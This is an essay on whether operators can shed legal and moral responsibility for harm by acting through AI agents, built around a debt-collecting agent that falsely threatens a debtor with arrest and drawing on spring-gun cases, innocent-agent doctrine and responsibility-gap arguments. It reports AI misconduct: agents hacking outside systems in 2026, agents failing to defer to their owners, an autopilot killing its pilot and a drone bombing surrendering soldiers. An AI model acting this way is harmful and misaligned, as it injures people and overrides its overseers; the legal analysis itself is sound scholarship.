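# Can an operator escape responsibility for harm by acting through an AI system?

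## What it would mean to pass responsibility to an AI system

Responsibility for harm done through artificial intelligence (AI) is a question in both law and moral philosophy. It arises when an operator, meaning a person or organisation that deploys an AI system for its own purposes, uses the system and someone gets hurt. The operator may say that the system did it. People have long said the same of employees, companies, animals and machines, and there is a good deal of law on each. An AI system is hard to fit among these because it can choose its own steps, as an employee can, but nobody can fine or imprison it.

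### The debt-collector case

Suppose a firm collects overdue debts for lenders, and the law forbids it to threaten debtors. The firm deploys an AI agent to phone and write to them. An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. The agent tells a woman who is two months behind on a loan that the police will arrest her on Friday unless she pays.

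In the United States, a collector who told her this would break the *Fair Debt Collection Practices Act* (1977). The Act bans any conduct "the natural consequence of which is to harass, oppress, or abuse" a person over a debt. It also bans threats of violence and threats of any step that the collector cannot lawfully take or does not intend to take. A debtor who sues individually can recover her actual losses plus up to $1,000. Lenders already use AI for the gentler parts of this work. *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, reports that borrowers now use lenders' AI to ask for more time or smaller payments, and that staff review the cases where the terms are still too high.

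The call about the arrest could come about in four ways. In the ordered version, the firm instructs the agent to threaten debtors. In the expected version, the instructions don't mention threats, but the firm sets a target for how much money to recover and knows from trials that the agent will threaten people to reach it. In the unexamined version, the firm has had enough complaints to suspect that the agent is threatening people, but it leaves the transcripts unread to avoid finding out, which lawyers call wilful blindness. In the unforeseen version, the firm tests the agent carefully on difficult calls and finds no threats, but the agent unexpectedly makes one after it is deployed. The debtor hears the same sentence in all four versions, so any difference in what the firm has to answer for must come from the firm's conduct and knowledge.

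### What the agent does, and who stands around it

*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, defines an autonomous AI agent as a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with four features. It keeps track of its situation across interactions, plans several steps towards a goal set by a user, uses outside tools and services to carry out those plans, and can act without a person approving each step. A plain chatbot has no tools and no lasting memory of this kind. In the debt-collector case, the firm might give the agent a list of accounts and a goal. The agent would look up payment histories, decide whom to ring first, choose the words, and try again the next day. Nobody at the firm asked for the sentence about the police, except in the version of the case where it was ordered.

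This is a good deal of independence, but it has limits. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, included only agents that could do most tasks independently while still relying on the person they act for at critical points. An agent has to recognise those points to ask for help, and agents have not always done so. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. Those were particular agents from early in the year, and others may do better. Still, a firm that deploys an agent of that sort has to build its own way of handing difficult debtors over to a human, because it cannot count on the agent to do so before the conversation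 turns hostile.

*Defining AI Agents* also distinguishes an agent's autonomy, the degree to which it acts without the user's involvement, from its capability, how well it performs. An operator can closely supervise a very capable agent or leave a poor one unsupervised, so autonomy is partly the operator's choice. The debt collector could have required an employee to approve every message. If it did not, somebody decided against it, presumably because approval costs money.

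The developer builds the AI system, the operator deploys it, the user works with it directly, and the victim suffers the harm. In the debt-collector case, these are an AI company, the collection firm, the employee who loads the day's accounts, and the woman who gets the call. One person can hold two of these roles. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok Bot phones businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, who bear the legal responsibility for the calls. Each subscriber is both user and operator. A victim may also have no contact with the system. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a New York City chatbot that wrongly told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written code telling it to give that answer. The city was the operator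 and the owners were the users, but if an owner had followed the advice, the victims would have been the workers.

Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, describes a person giving a task to one agent, which divides the work among thousands of subagents. Nobody can then easily reconstruct which decision led to which outcome. This makes evidence harder to gather, but it does not by itself show that the person who gave the task is any less responsible for the result.

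### Three senses of "could not"

An operator who uses an AI system to do harm often could not, in some sense, have done it directly. This can be true in three different ways.

Sometimes the law forbids an act, even though the company is able to do it. A debt collector, for example, may not threaten people. The question is then whether a rule against doing something also forbids having it done. The US Act was evidently meant to catch collectors who hide behind somebody else. It mostly excludes lenders collecting their own debts, but the FTC text covers a lender that uses another name suggesting that a third person is collecting. The Act also covers information about a debt that reaches anyone "directly or indirectly", through any medium, so the communication need not be in a human voice.

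Sometimes the operator could not carry out the act without the AI. A firm with ten employees cannot phone fifty thousand debtors in an evening, or work out what each of them fears most. Someone who cannot write code cannot break into a company's computers. O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that many things people do with computers are crimes or civil wrongs, and that AI agents will become increasingly able to do them. In such cases the AI is a large part of the explanation, because the harm would not have happened without it. But the harm also would not have happened if the operator had not acquired a power to do harm that it had lacked.

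Sometimes an operator is permitted and able to do something but unwilling to bear the guilt or the damage to their reputation. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, give an example that doesn't involve a computer. The head of a university department wants to abolish the study of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in. She has the authority and the means to do it alone, but she wants to avoid the anger of the phlogiston specialists. She therefore hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows all want the subject gone. When the complaints come, she says that the committee decided.

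One operator can be in all three positions. The debt collector may be legally barred from making threats, short of staff, and employing people who would hate to frighten a sick woman over the phone. It still helps to distinguish the positions, because an argument that addresses one may not apply to the others. For example, a court ruling that extends the ban on threats to those made by a machine would not address the department head's case.

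### The kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" is ambiguous too. H. L. A. Hart, the English philosopher of law, showed this in 1968 with a short story about a ship's captain, which Talbert (2016) reprints and explains in *Moral Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, meaning he had a duty. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning he caused it, though he always blamed the winter storms. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning he could understand and control what he did. A criminal court held him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property. Finally, Hart calls him morally responsible for many deaths.

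Four of these ideas bear on operators. Causal responsibility for a harm means being a key part of the explanation of why it happened. Someone is morally responsible for a harm if others may fairly demand reasons for it from them, and they may deserve blame for it. Someone is legally liable if they can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. The duty to give an account is the duty to give reasons for the harm when people ask, whether or not blame follows.

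An operator's remark that the AI did it is very like the captain's remark about the storms, and Talbert shows what is wrong with it. If a sober captain would have brought the ship through the storms, and even a drunk one would have got home in fair weather, then both the drinking and the storms explain the wreck. Pointing to the storms adds a cause, but the captain's drinking is still a cause too. Similarly, the agent's choice of words helps to explain its threat to the debtor, and so does the firm's decision to give it a telephone and a target. In this explanatory sense, the firm is causally responsible in all four versions, including the one in which it was careful.

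Moral responsibility requires more than causing harm. Rubel and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had some duty in the matter, helped to cause the outcome, and had the necessary capacities, including access to the relevant information. In Talbert's example, a two-year-old who drops a borrowed phone causes the damage, but nobody should blame her. In Duff's (2009) *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, a child charging down a hallway knocks an adult guest into a Ming vase. The guest's body breaks the vase, but the guest is not at fault.

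Legal liability and moral responsibility can each exist without the other. Duff mentions a British offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled waters. A person can be convicted of it without knowing, or having any way of knowing, that the pollution is happening, which Duff thinks unjust. Conversely, a guest who breaks the vase through carelessness deserves blame but is not guilty of criminal damage, which requires at least recklessness. Similarly, a lender that threatens its own borrowers in its own name is plainly to blame, but it will usually not have broken the US Act on debt collection, whatever other laws it has broken.

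The duty to give an account is the hardest of the four to lose. In another of Duff's examples, you come home to find that a neighbour has driven into your parked car. He may have swerved to miss a small boy, or the steering may have failed although he had maintained it properly. Either explanation would clear him of blame, but he still has to give it, and you could fairly criticise him if he shrugged and walked off. Duff calls this first stage answerability and distinguishes it from liability, where blame or conviction follows if the answer is not good enough. Gardner (2008) goes further in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, a chapter of *The Legacy of H.L.A. Hart*. He takes the basic kind of responsibility to be the ability to explain oneself as a rational being, and he argues that Hart misjudged its importance by tying it too closely to possible consequences such as blame and punishment.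 We often want to know why someone did something, and not only so that we can punish them.

In the unforeseen version of the debt-collector case, the firm helped to cause the threat, but it may deserve no blame if its testing really was careful. It may also escape legal liability, because the FTC text excuses a collector whose violation was unintentional and came from a genuine error despite procedures "reasonably adapted to avoid any such error". But the collector must prove this, so once the debtor has shown that the firm broke the Act, the firm has to explain itself or pay. Duff describes the same arrangement in some criminal statutes, under which a shopkeeper who has sold unsafe food must show that she took all reasonable precautions. The firm can therefore have a duty to explain what happened even if it is neither to blame nor liable. A firm that left its transcripts unread would have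 trouble doing so, because leaving them unread is not a procedure for avoiding errors.

"Passing" responsibility to an AI system could mean that the operator stops bearing it or that the system starts to, and the first can happen without the second. Causal responsibility doesn't require a mind, so even a storm can have it. Moral responsibility requires more. Rubel and colleagues observe that we may be impressed when an autopilot brings a ship through bad weather, but it would be odd to respect the autopilot for it. Resenting a machine is no more reasonable. Current law is similar in this respect. O'Keefe and colleagues write that it addresses its commands to human beings and regulates even companies through the people who act for them; an animal that does damage has not broken the law. If that is right, an operator can't transfer its moral responsibility or liability to an AI by using one,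 and either the operator keeps it or nobody has it.

### Four views

Writers on this question hold roughly four views. Some hold that the operator is the perpetrator, because the AI system is only a means of acting, like a weapon or a person tricked into delivering poison. Others hold that a system which learns can do harm that neither its developer nor its operator could predict or control, and that nobody is responsible when this happens. For example, OpenAI's agents surprised their makers by hacking into Hugging Face in July 2026. A third group, including Rubel and colleagues, holds that operators stay responsible but avoid answering for the harm through agency laundering, which means obscuring their own part in it behind a process, so that people demand reasons from the process instead. A fourth group holds that the AI system should itself answer for the harm as a separate party. O'Keefe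 and colleagues go part of the way towards this view by proposing that the law place duties directly on AI agents while leaving room for the people behind them to be liable.

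## The view that the operator is the perpetrator

The simplest of the four views is that using an AI system makes no difference to who did the harm. If a firm uses an AI agent to frighten debtors, the firm has frightened them, just as it would have if a manager had made the calls. Most of the support for this view comes from cases that predate computers, in which people hurt others by means of dogs, guns rigged to fire by themselves, children, and servants who did not know what they were carrying. Courts usually decided that the person who arranged the harm had committed the wrong.

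### Spring guns

A spring gun is a firearm fixed in place with a wire tied to its trigger, so that anyone who walks into the wire or opens a door fires it. English landowners once set them in woods and gardens. In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man gathering nuts in somebody else's wood stepped on a wire, and a gun wounded him. According to *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840), a Connecticut case that discussed the English one, the wood held nine or ten guns and the man had notice of them. He lost, and one of the judges, Holroyd, reasoned that a man who knows about the guns and trespasses anyway has fired the gun himself. On that reasoning, a landowner could lawfully shoot trespassers as long as he put up a sign first.

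The decision caused a storm of protest, according to *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, Yale Law Journal, 1926). In 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to kill or seriously injure, except inside a house at night. The later ban in the *Offences Against The Person Act, 1861* also covers anyone who knowingly leaves such a gun in place after someone else has set it. An operator who takes over a threatening AI agent from a predecessor and lets it run is in much the same position.

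*Bird v Holbrook* (1828) concerned a shooting from before the ban, so the judges had to rely on general principles. After thieves stole flowers and roots from his tulip garden, a man set a spring gun there without telling anyone. Bird went in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun wounded him severely above the knee, according to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a summary for law students. This time the injured man won. One judge, Burrough, pointed out that the owner could not even have detained Bird if he had been there, and said that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". Chief Justice Best, who had helped decide the earlier case for the landowner, thought the lack of a warning was important because it suggested that the owner wanted to hurt intruders and not merely keep them out. An operator who hides what an AI system does invites the same inference about intent.

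*State v. Moore* (1863) shows that Burrough's rule does not forbid devices as such. After a burglary, a blacksmith in Colebrook, Connecticut, began leaving three loaded guns in his shop at night with strings on the triggers, and the state prosecuted him for endangering people on the road outside. The judge, Butler, agreed that a man may not do indirectly what he may not do directly, and then asked what the blacksmith could have done directly. Connecticut had treated breaking into a shop at night as burglary since 1650, and people could lawfully kill to prevent a burglary. The blacksmith could therefore have shot a burglar himself, so he could also set a gun to do it. He won the case because the jury had not found that stray shot would get through the walls with enough force to hurt a passer-by.

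The best-known American case is the Iowa Supreme Court's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that people had been breaking into for ten years. They tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to fire when the bedroom door opened. Edward aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion, and they put up no warning. Marvin Katko came to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and lost much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court let the award stand. It relied on the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, under which a landowner cannot do with a mechanical device what he could not do in person. It also quoted the US Supreme Court, which said in 1922 that the injury from a spring gun is "no more justified than if he had held the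 gun and fired it".

Criminal courts have taken the same view. In Virginia, a spring gun in a shoe repair shop killed a policeman who was trying the door. A jury convicted the owner of murder without having to decide whether the gun was partly to blame.

Larson, the one judge who dissented in *Katko*, thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to shoot anyone, since both had said that they only wanted to frighten intruders. This is a serious point, but it has little to do with the device, since a man holding a gun may also say that he only meant to frighten. Iowa later avoided the problem with a statute, the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017), which makes it a crime to set a gun or trap that is meant for a person to trigger and that can seriously injure them. A prosecutor need not prove that the owner wanted to hurt anyone, or that anyone got hurt.

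Bohlen and Burns doubted that the rule against doing indirectly what one may not do directly was a general principle of the common law. People may put broken glass on a wall or barbed wire round a field, though an owner standing there could hardly ever lawfully cut a harmless trespasser's hands. Courts allow the glass and the wire because the injuries are slight, people know to expect them, and an owner cannot patrol a whole boundary. So an owner may sometimes lawfully do a little more harm through a device than in person. This doesn't help the debt collector much, because a threat of arrest is not a slight harm that people know to expect, and the firm has other ways to ask for its money.

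### Devices that can tell people apart

The two writers worried mainly that spring guns cannot discriminate. The law lets people use force against intruders only on conditions. They must usually give a warning, they must use no more force than the intrusion calls for, and they may kill only in the face of grave danger. A person at the door can meet these conditions, but a spring gun gives no warning, has only one degree of force, and treats a burglar, a lost child and a policeman alike.

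This affects what happens after a mistake. The law excuses an owner or watchman who shoots somebody he honestly and reasonably takes for a dangerous burglar. In *State v. Green* (1921), a South Carolina court refused this excuse to an owner whose spring gun had killed a trespasser in an empty house. Bohlen and Burns agreed, because even in suspicious circumstances a person on the spot might notice something that revealed the truth and hold his fire, which a spring gun cannot do.

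An AI system with a camera and a loudspeaker might recognise the neighbour's son, tell him to go home, and call the police about a stranger. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) revisits *Katko* with such machines in mind. If a device can tell people apart, it is fair to ask how much of the old argument still applies.

The result in *Katko* would be the same even if the shotgun could identify thieves perfectly, because Katko was a thief. The Brineys lost because the law does not allow anyone to maim a person to protect fruit jars. Similarly, in the debt-collector case, the agent called the right woman and she did owe the money, but the threat was still unlawful because the firm may not falsely threaten any debtor with arrest. More accurate targeting helps an operator only where the law allows the operator to harm some people and not others.

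Where the law does allow this, as it may when a family is asleep in the house, the argument of 1926 is weaker. A system that could warn, wait and look again would give a harmless visitor much of the protection that Bohlen and Burns expected from a human guard. Its owner could reasonably ask to be excused for honest mistakes, as a watchman's employer is. But that excuse requires somebody to have believed that the visitor was dangerous. The owner was asleep and had no belief about the visitor, and it is far from clear that a camera system's classification of a figure in the dark is a belief.

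A system's ability to discriminate between cases also gives its operator a new excuse. The Brineys made every decision themselves, including the choice of gun, the door and the height of the barrel, but the debt collector's agent chooses its own words. The more a system resembles a watchman, the more easily its operator can claim that it acted on its own, an excuse courts have often heard about human beings.

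### Innocent agents

Suppose a man gives a courier a parcel with a bomb in it, and the courier, who doesn't know about the bomb, delivers it to the victim. English criminal law traditionally distinguished the principal, who commits the crime, from the accessory, who helps or encourages him. An accessory's guilt depends on the principal's crime. The courier committed no crime, so if the sender were only an accessory, there would be no crime for him to be an accessory to. The innocent-agent doctrine avoids this absurd result by treating the delivery as the sender's own act, which makes him the principal and guilty of murder.

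The doctrine has three elements. The defendant must cause another person to carry out the forbidden act. That person must be innocent of the crime, perhaps because he doesn't know the facts or is too young or too mentally ill to be criminally responsible. And the defendant must have whatever guilty mind the crime requires. If the courier hears ticking, guesses what is in the parcel and delivers it anyway, he is no longer innocent. He becomes a principal, and the sender is guilty as his accomplice.

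The classic case is *R v Michael* (1840). Catherine Michael wanted to kill her baby. She gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a solution of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Some days later the nurse's five-year-old child took it down and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, treating the child's act as hers.

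What makes this case useful here is that the mother's plan went wrong in the middle. She chose the poison and the victim, but the nurse did not do as she was told, and the mother had not reckoned with the child at all. A firm that orders its agent to frighten a debtor into paying has also chosen the means and the victim without choosing every step. It can truthfully say that it never wrote the sentence about the police. On the view that the operator is the perpetrator, this no more helps the firm than the nurse's reluctance helped the mother. (An intermediary's choice can sometimes replace the earlier act as the legal cause of a harm, but the child's did not.)

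Suppose an adult sends a six-year-old into a shop to take a purse, or a man in a restaurant asks a stranger to pass him a coat that he falsely says is his. The adult and the man are the thieves, even though someone else took the property for them.

Statutes express the idea in different ways. Under section 2(b) of Title 18 of the US Code, anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would be a federal crime when done directly by him or another person. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that many American states have drawn on, is closer to the old doctrine. It makes someone accountable for another's conduct if he has the guilty mind the offence requires and causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in that conduct.

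Section 25 of the German Criminal Code punishes as a perpetrator anyone who commits an offence himself or through another. German lawyers call the person who acts through another the *Hintermann* ("man behind") and ask whether he controlled what happened, for example because he knew something that the person in front did not. The person in front can also be guilty. In 1994 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that members of East Germany's National Defence Council were perpetrators of killings at the border, although the guards who fired were guilty too, because the leaders had controlled an organisation in which they could rely on guards to fire.

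International law has adopted this view. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, explains that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, recognises crimes that a person commits alone, jointly, or through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Because of that last clause, even if a court one day found an AI system guilty of a crime, the operator behind it would still be a perpetrator.

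### Hallevy's three models

The criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy has done more than most to apply these ideas to AI. *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (Hallevy, 2024) sets out three models, which go back to books and articles from the 2010s.

Under the *perpetration-by-another* model, the AI system is an instrument, and the perpetrator is the programmer who built it to commit the offence or the user who told it to. In one of Hallevy's early examples, someone buys a robot servant and orders it to attack any intruder, which is no different from ordering a dog to attack. The model plainly fits a debt collector that orders its AI agent to make threats, if the threats amount to a crime such as extortion. Hallevy does not think the model fits a system that works out for itself how to commit an offence nobody wanted.

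Hallevy's *natural-probable-consequence* model comes from the law on accomplices. If two people rob a bank and one of them shoots a guard, some legal systems also hold the other responsible for the shooting, because it was a predictable result of the robbery. Hallevy's example for AI is an autopilot instructed to complete a mission. The human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back, and the program treats him as a threat to the mission and kills him. The programmers did not intend to kill anyone. If they should have foreseen the killing, under the model they are guilty of an offence of negligence, but not of murder. The model is harsher on people who were already planning a crime. If the system commits a further crime along the way, they may be guilty of that crime as though they had intended it.

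Under this model, a firm that expected its agent to threaten people would be liable even if it had not asked the agent to do so. But the model rests on a disputed doctrine, which the Model Penal Code omits and which California stopped using to convict accomplices of murder in 2018. Many lawyers think it is wrong to convict people of serious crimes they did not intend, even when the intermediary is a human being.

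The *direct liability* model treats the AI system as an offender if it meets the physical and mental requirements of the crime. This is a version of the view that AI systems should answer as separate parties, but Hallevy does not use it to excuse operators. The models can apply together, so the user could still stand trial even if the AI system were also guilty.

### Whether a machine needs the doctrine

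The term "innocent agent" fits an AI system awkwardly. The Model Penal Code refers to an innocent *person* and the Rome Statute to another *person*, and an AI system is not a person under either. An ingenious defence lawyer might argue that the operator committed the crime neither in person nor through another person, and so did not commit it in any way the statute recognises.

Coco argues that a person who uses an AI system to commit a crime commits it directly, because the system "*is* an instrument", whereas an innocent agent is a human being whom someone uses like one. Coco imagines a cyberwarfare specialist who secretly alters the training data for an enemy's targeting system so that it will mistake hospitals and shelters for military targets. The enemy's officers deploy the system without knowing this, and it strikes civilians, as the specialist intended. If the tampering counts as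 an attack, Coco writes, the specialist has used the weapon much as if he had pulled the trigger himself. Other writers would call this perpetration through another, but Coco thinks the label matters little because the human being is a perpetrator either way.

This refutes the lawyer's argument. Courts convicted people who set spring guns without relying on the idea of an innocent agent, and no one thinks a special doctrine is needed to convict someone who poisons a well. American prosecutors can also use Section 2(b), which requires only that the defendant willfully caused the act and does not require the intermediary to be a person.

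Still, calling the AI system a tool does not settle whether the operator is responsible when it departs from his plan. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, notes that criminal law has traditionally targeted whoever operates a technology, and that generative AI blurs the line between a tool and an independent actor. Unlike a hammer, the nurse, the five-year-old and the collection agent could each depart from the defendant's plan. When that happens, a court has to decide whether the result was still the defendant's doing, and *R v Michael* will help it more than any case about a hammer. The sensible course is probably to treat the AI system as a tool when deciding who the perpetrator is, and to use the innocent-agent cases when deciding how far it can depart from the plan before the result is no longer the operator's doing.

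An AI system can also act through a person. *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI agents will hire people for odd jobs through online labour platforms. Someone who carries stolen goods for an AI agent without knowing they are stolen would be an innocent agent in the traditional legal sense. The prosecutor would then have to look past both the carrier and the AI system for a guilty party. If the operator wanted the goods moved, he is the perpetrator, acting through two intermediaries instead of one.

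### The need for a guilty operator

If the operator did not intend the harm, there may be no perpetrator. In the same post, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent commits insider trading or attacks a competitor's computers. The author concludes that a crime has occurred and no one is responsible for it. That does not always follow, because the user may have known what the agent was likely to do, and may owe compensation even if he has committed no crime. But the author is right that treating the agent's act as the user's act does not give the user a guilty mind, just as a man who sends a parcel he believes to be full of books is not a murderer if it explodes and kills someone.

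Under this view, the firm's responsibility therefore differs across the four versions of the debt-collector case. The firm is the perpetrator if it ordered the threats, and the case against it is nearly as strong if it expected them. If it left the transcripts unread, much depends on whether a court treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If it tested carefully and found nothing, it has no guilty mind and could be guilty only of an offence that does not require one.

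The same facts can also lead to different verdicts under different laws. Coco describes a general who deploys an autonomous weapon knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before, and the weapon destroys a school. The general could be guilty under a rule that accepts recklessness, as the Yugoslavia tribunal's did for attacks on civilians. The prosecution might fail at the International Criminal Court, which normally requires intent and knowledge.

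Just Security describes two American cases that show how this works with other intermediaries. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two very large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had been out of control or threatened someone about thirty times, and people had repeatedly told her to muzzle and train them. She kept walking them unmuzzled, and they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, although nobody thought she wanted the neighbour dead, and the California Supreme Court held that the charge required her to be aware that she was endangering life. In Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company and charged the backup driver, who investigators found had been distracted by a streaming device. In both cases prosecutors looked for a person at fault rather than blaming the dogs or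 the car. The Tempe case also shows that this person may not be the company that put the machine on the road.

### Offences that require a particular person

Some crimes can't easily be committed through someone else. In *Thornton v Mitchell*, an English case of 1940, a bus conductor signalled to his driver that it was safe to reverse, and the bus hit two pedestrians. The driver had reasonably relied on the signal, so he was not guilty of careless driving, and the conductor could not be an accomplice to a crime the driver had not committed. Lawyers usually add that the conductor could not have been the perpetrator either, because he was not driving. The same difficulty could arise with an AI system wherever a crime requires the offender to drive, swear an oath or marry. A court would have to decide whether the operator does these things when the system does something like them.

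Other offences apply only to people with a certain status, such as public officials or banks. Section 2(b) often allows someone without that status to be convicted. In *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983), the defendant split up a large sum of cash so that the banks he visited would not report it to the government. Only the banks had a duty to report, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction for causing them not to report. This was possible because the banks had the status he lacked. An AI system is not an official or a bank, so using one does not supply the status an operator lacks.

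This apparent loophole for operators is rarely created by the AI. The US Act exempts lenders that collect their own debts, whether a clerk or an AI agent makes the calls. A firm that is a debt collector remains one when it buys an agent. As with the Connecticut blacksmith, using the device does not change the operator's legal position.

### The argument in 2026

These questions became urgent in 2026, when AI agents broke into company and government computers without permission. The companies that built the agents were often also their operators. In *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, the programmer who blogs as mortoray (2026) lists break-ins by systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, notes that nobody had faced any consequences by mid-October, and accuses the companies of hiding behind a supposed responsibility gap. Liability under hacking laws in the G20 countries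 generally depends on whether someone gained or attempted access, whether they had a right to it, and whether they intended it. mortoray considers the access and the lack of right clear, and argues that the intent requirement is met because the break-ins were a foreseeable result of deliberate design choices.

In most criminal law, foreseeing that something may happen is different from intending it, and many offences require at least a near-certainty. mortoray also argues that an intention to hack one system carries over if the attacker ends up in another. This argument is stronger, because some of these agents were running cybersecurity exercises and their operators did want them to attack something. But a company may lawfully attack its own test system, and it is hard to see how that intention becomes criminal when the agent reaches someone else's. Anthropic said in September that its models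 had been told they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. If so, a charge that punishes carelessness would fit better, where the law has one.

*If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (Common Dreams, 2026) states the view in its title and asks whether executives would adopt stronger safety measures if they faced prosecution whenever an autonomous system they had created committed a cyberattack. Perhaps they would, but prosecuting them in every such case would require a new rule, because an executive who had taken every reasonable care would not be guilty under existing law.

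Farrar describes a more cautious version by Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain. Drawing on medieval English law on animals, they compare New York City's chatbot to a Pomeranian, which does little damage and has a clear owner, so the city should correct its mistakes and compensate people. A system that ranks emergency patients is more like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner who must answer for it. They think existing law may fail only with "wolves", dangerous systems that nobody controls. A debt collector's agent has an owner who can switch it off, so it is not a wolf. But an owner can be liable for a dog's bite without having attacked anyone, so this comparison supports the operator's liability better than it supports calling the operator a perpetrator.

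Neely (2026), in *The Perp Walk*, objects that an injured person learns very little from being told "the company is responsible". Civil claims, criminal charges and directors' duties have different tests, so someone must specify which law applies and what evidence would satisfy it. Neely cites a recent American appeals ruling in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over a shopping agent. For one computer-access claim, at a preliminary stage, the court treated the customer, not the company that provided the agent, as the party who had accessed Amazon's site. The ruling is consistent with the view that a human being acts through the machine. It also shows that either of two parties might count as the one acting, and that the wording of the particular law may decide which.

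Some critics would avoid asking who committed the AI's crime. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes a new offence of failing to prevent harm, so that prosecutors would not have to fit an AI's conduct to the elements of an existing crime. They would instead prove the harm and its connection to the company's systems, and the company would be liable for its own failure. Britain already has such offences for bribery, tax evasion and fraud by people acting for a company, with a defence for companies that had reasonable procedures in place. Iowa similarly made it a crime to set a spring gun, so prosecutors did not have to prove what the owner had intended the gun to do.

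## The view that a learning system leaves nobody responsible

An operator who neither wanted nor expected a harm is hard to call its perpetrator. Some writers go further and argue that when a learning machine does the harm, nobody may be responsible for it. They call this a responsibility gap: someone seems to be owed an answer for the harm, but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. Andreas Matthias named the idea and gave its best-known argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

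### Control and foresight

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, because everybody knows what a candle does, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to. The manufacturer transfers control of a machine to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do, and she accepts responsibility when she switches it on. Sometimes neither is at fault and society bears the loss, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute radio delay, and it falls into a hole.

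Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, then avoids ground that resembles the difficult stretches. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound, and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars, which was not in the program at launch. In another example, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. In a third, a robot dog that adjusts its own gait starts galloping to save its battery and injures a child.

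The argument behind these cases is roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. A machine that goes on learning while in use will do things that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict or control.
3. So neither of them is responsible for those things.
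4. The machine is not responsible for them either.
5. So nobody is.

Most of the paper defends premise 2. In older software, a programmer writes every instruction and so is responsible for any error. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, stores what it has learned across a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly. People can only test it and watch what it does. If it also learns by trial and error while in use, some errors are unavoidable, so an error no longer shows that somebody built the machine badly. Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, and that human supervisors often cannot help, since nobody could direct sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building from moment to moment.

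Premise 2 is more convincing for the lift, which keeps changing its own program, than for the debt collector's agent. An agent built on a language model may learn little that lasts while it works. If so, the system the firm tests in March is much the same as the one that phones debtors in April. It can still surprise the firm, because debtors will say things that no tester thought of. But the firm, unlike the lift's owner, can find out through testing what its system is likely to do.

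### A weapon that chooses its own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The system hits its intended target and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime.

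Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be blamed. If the programmers warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. They also could not predict the choices of a system that learns from experience, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Armies would prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders only influence what it does, and punishing him would be unfair. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that would move us to pity. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would be pointless.

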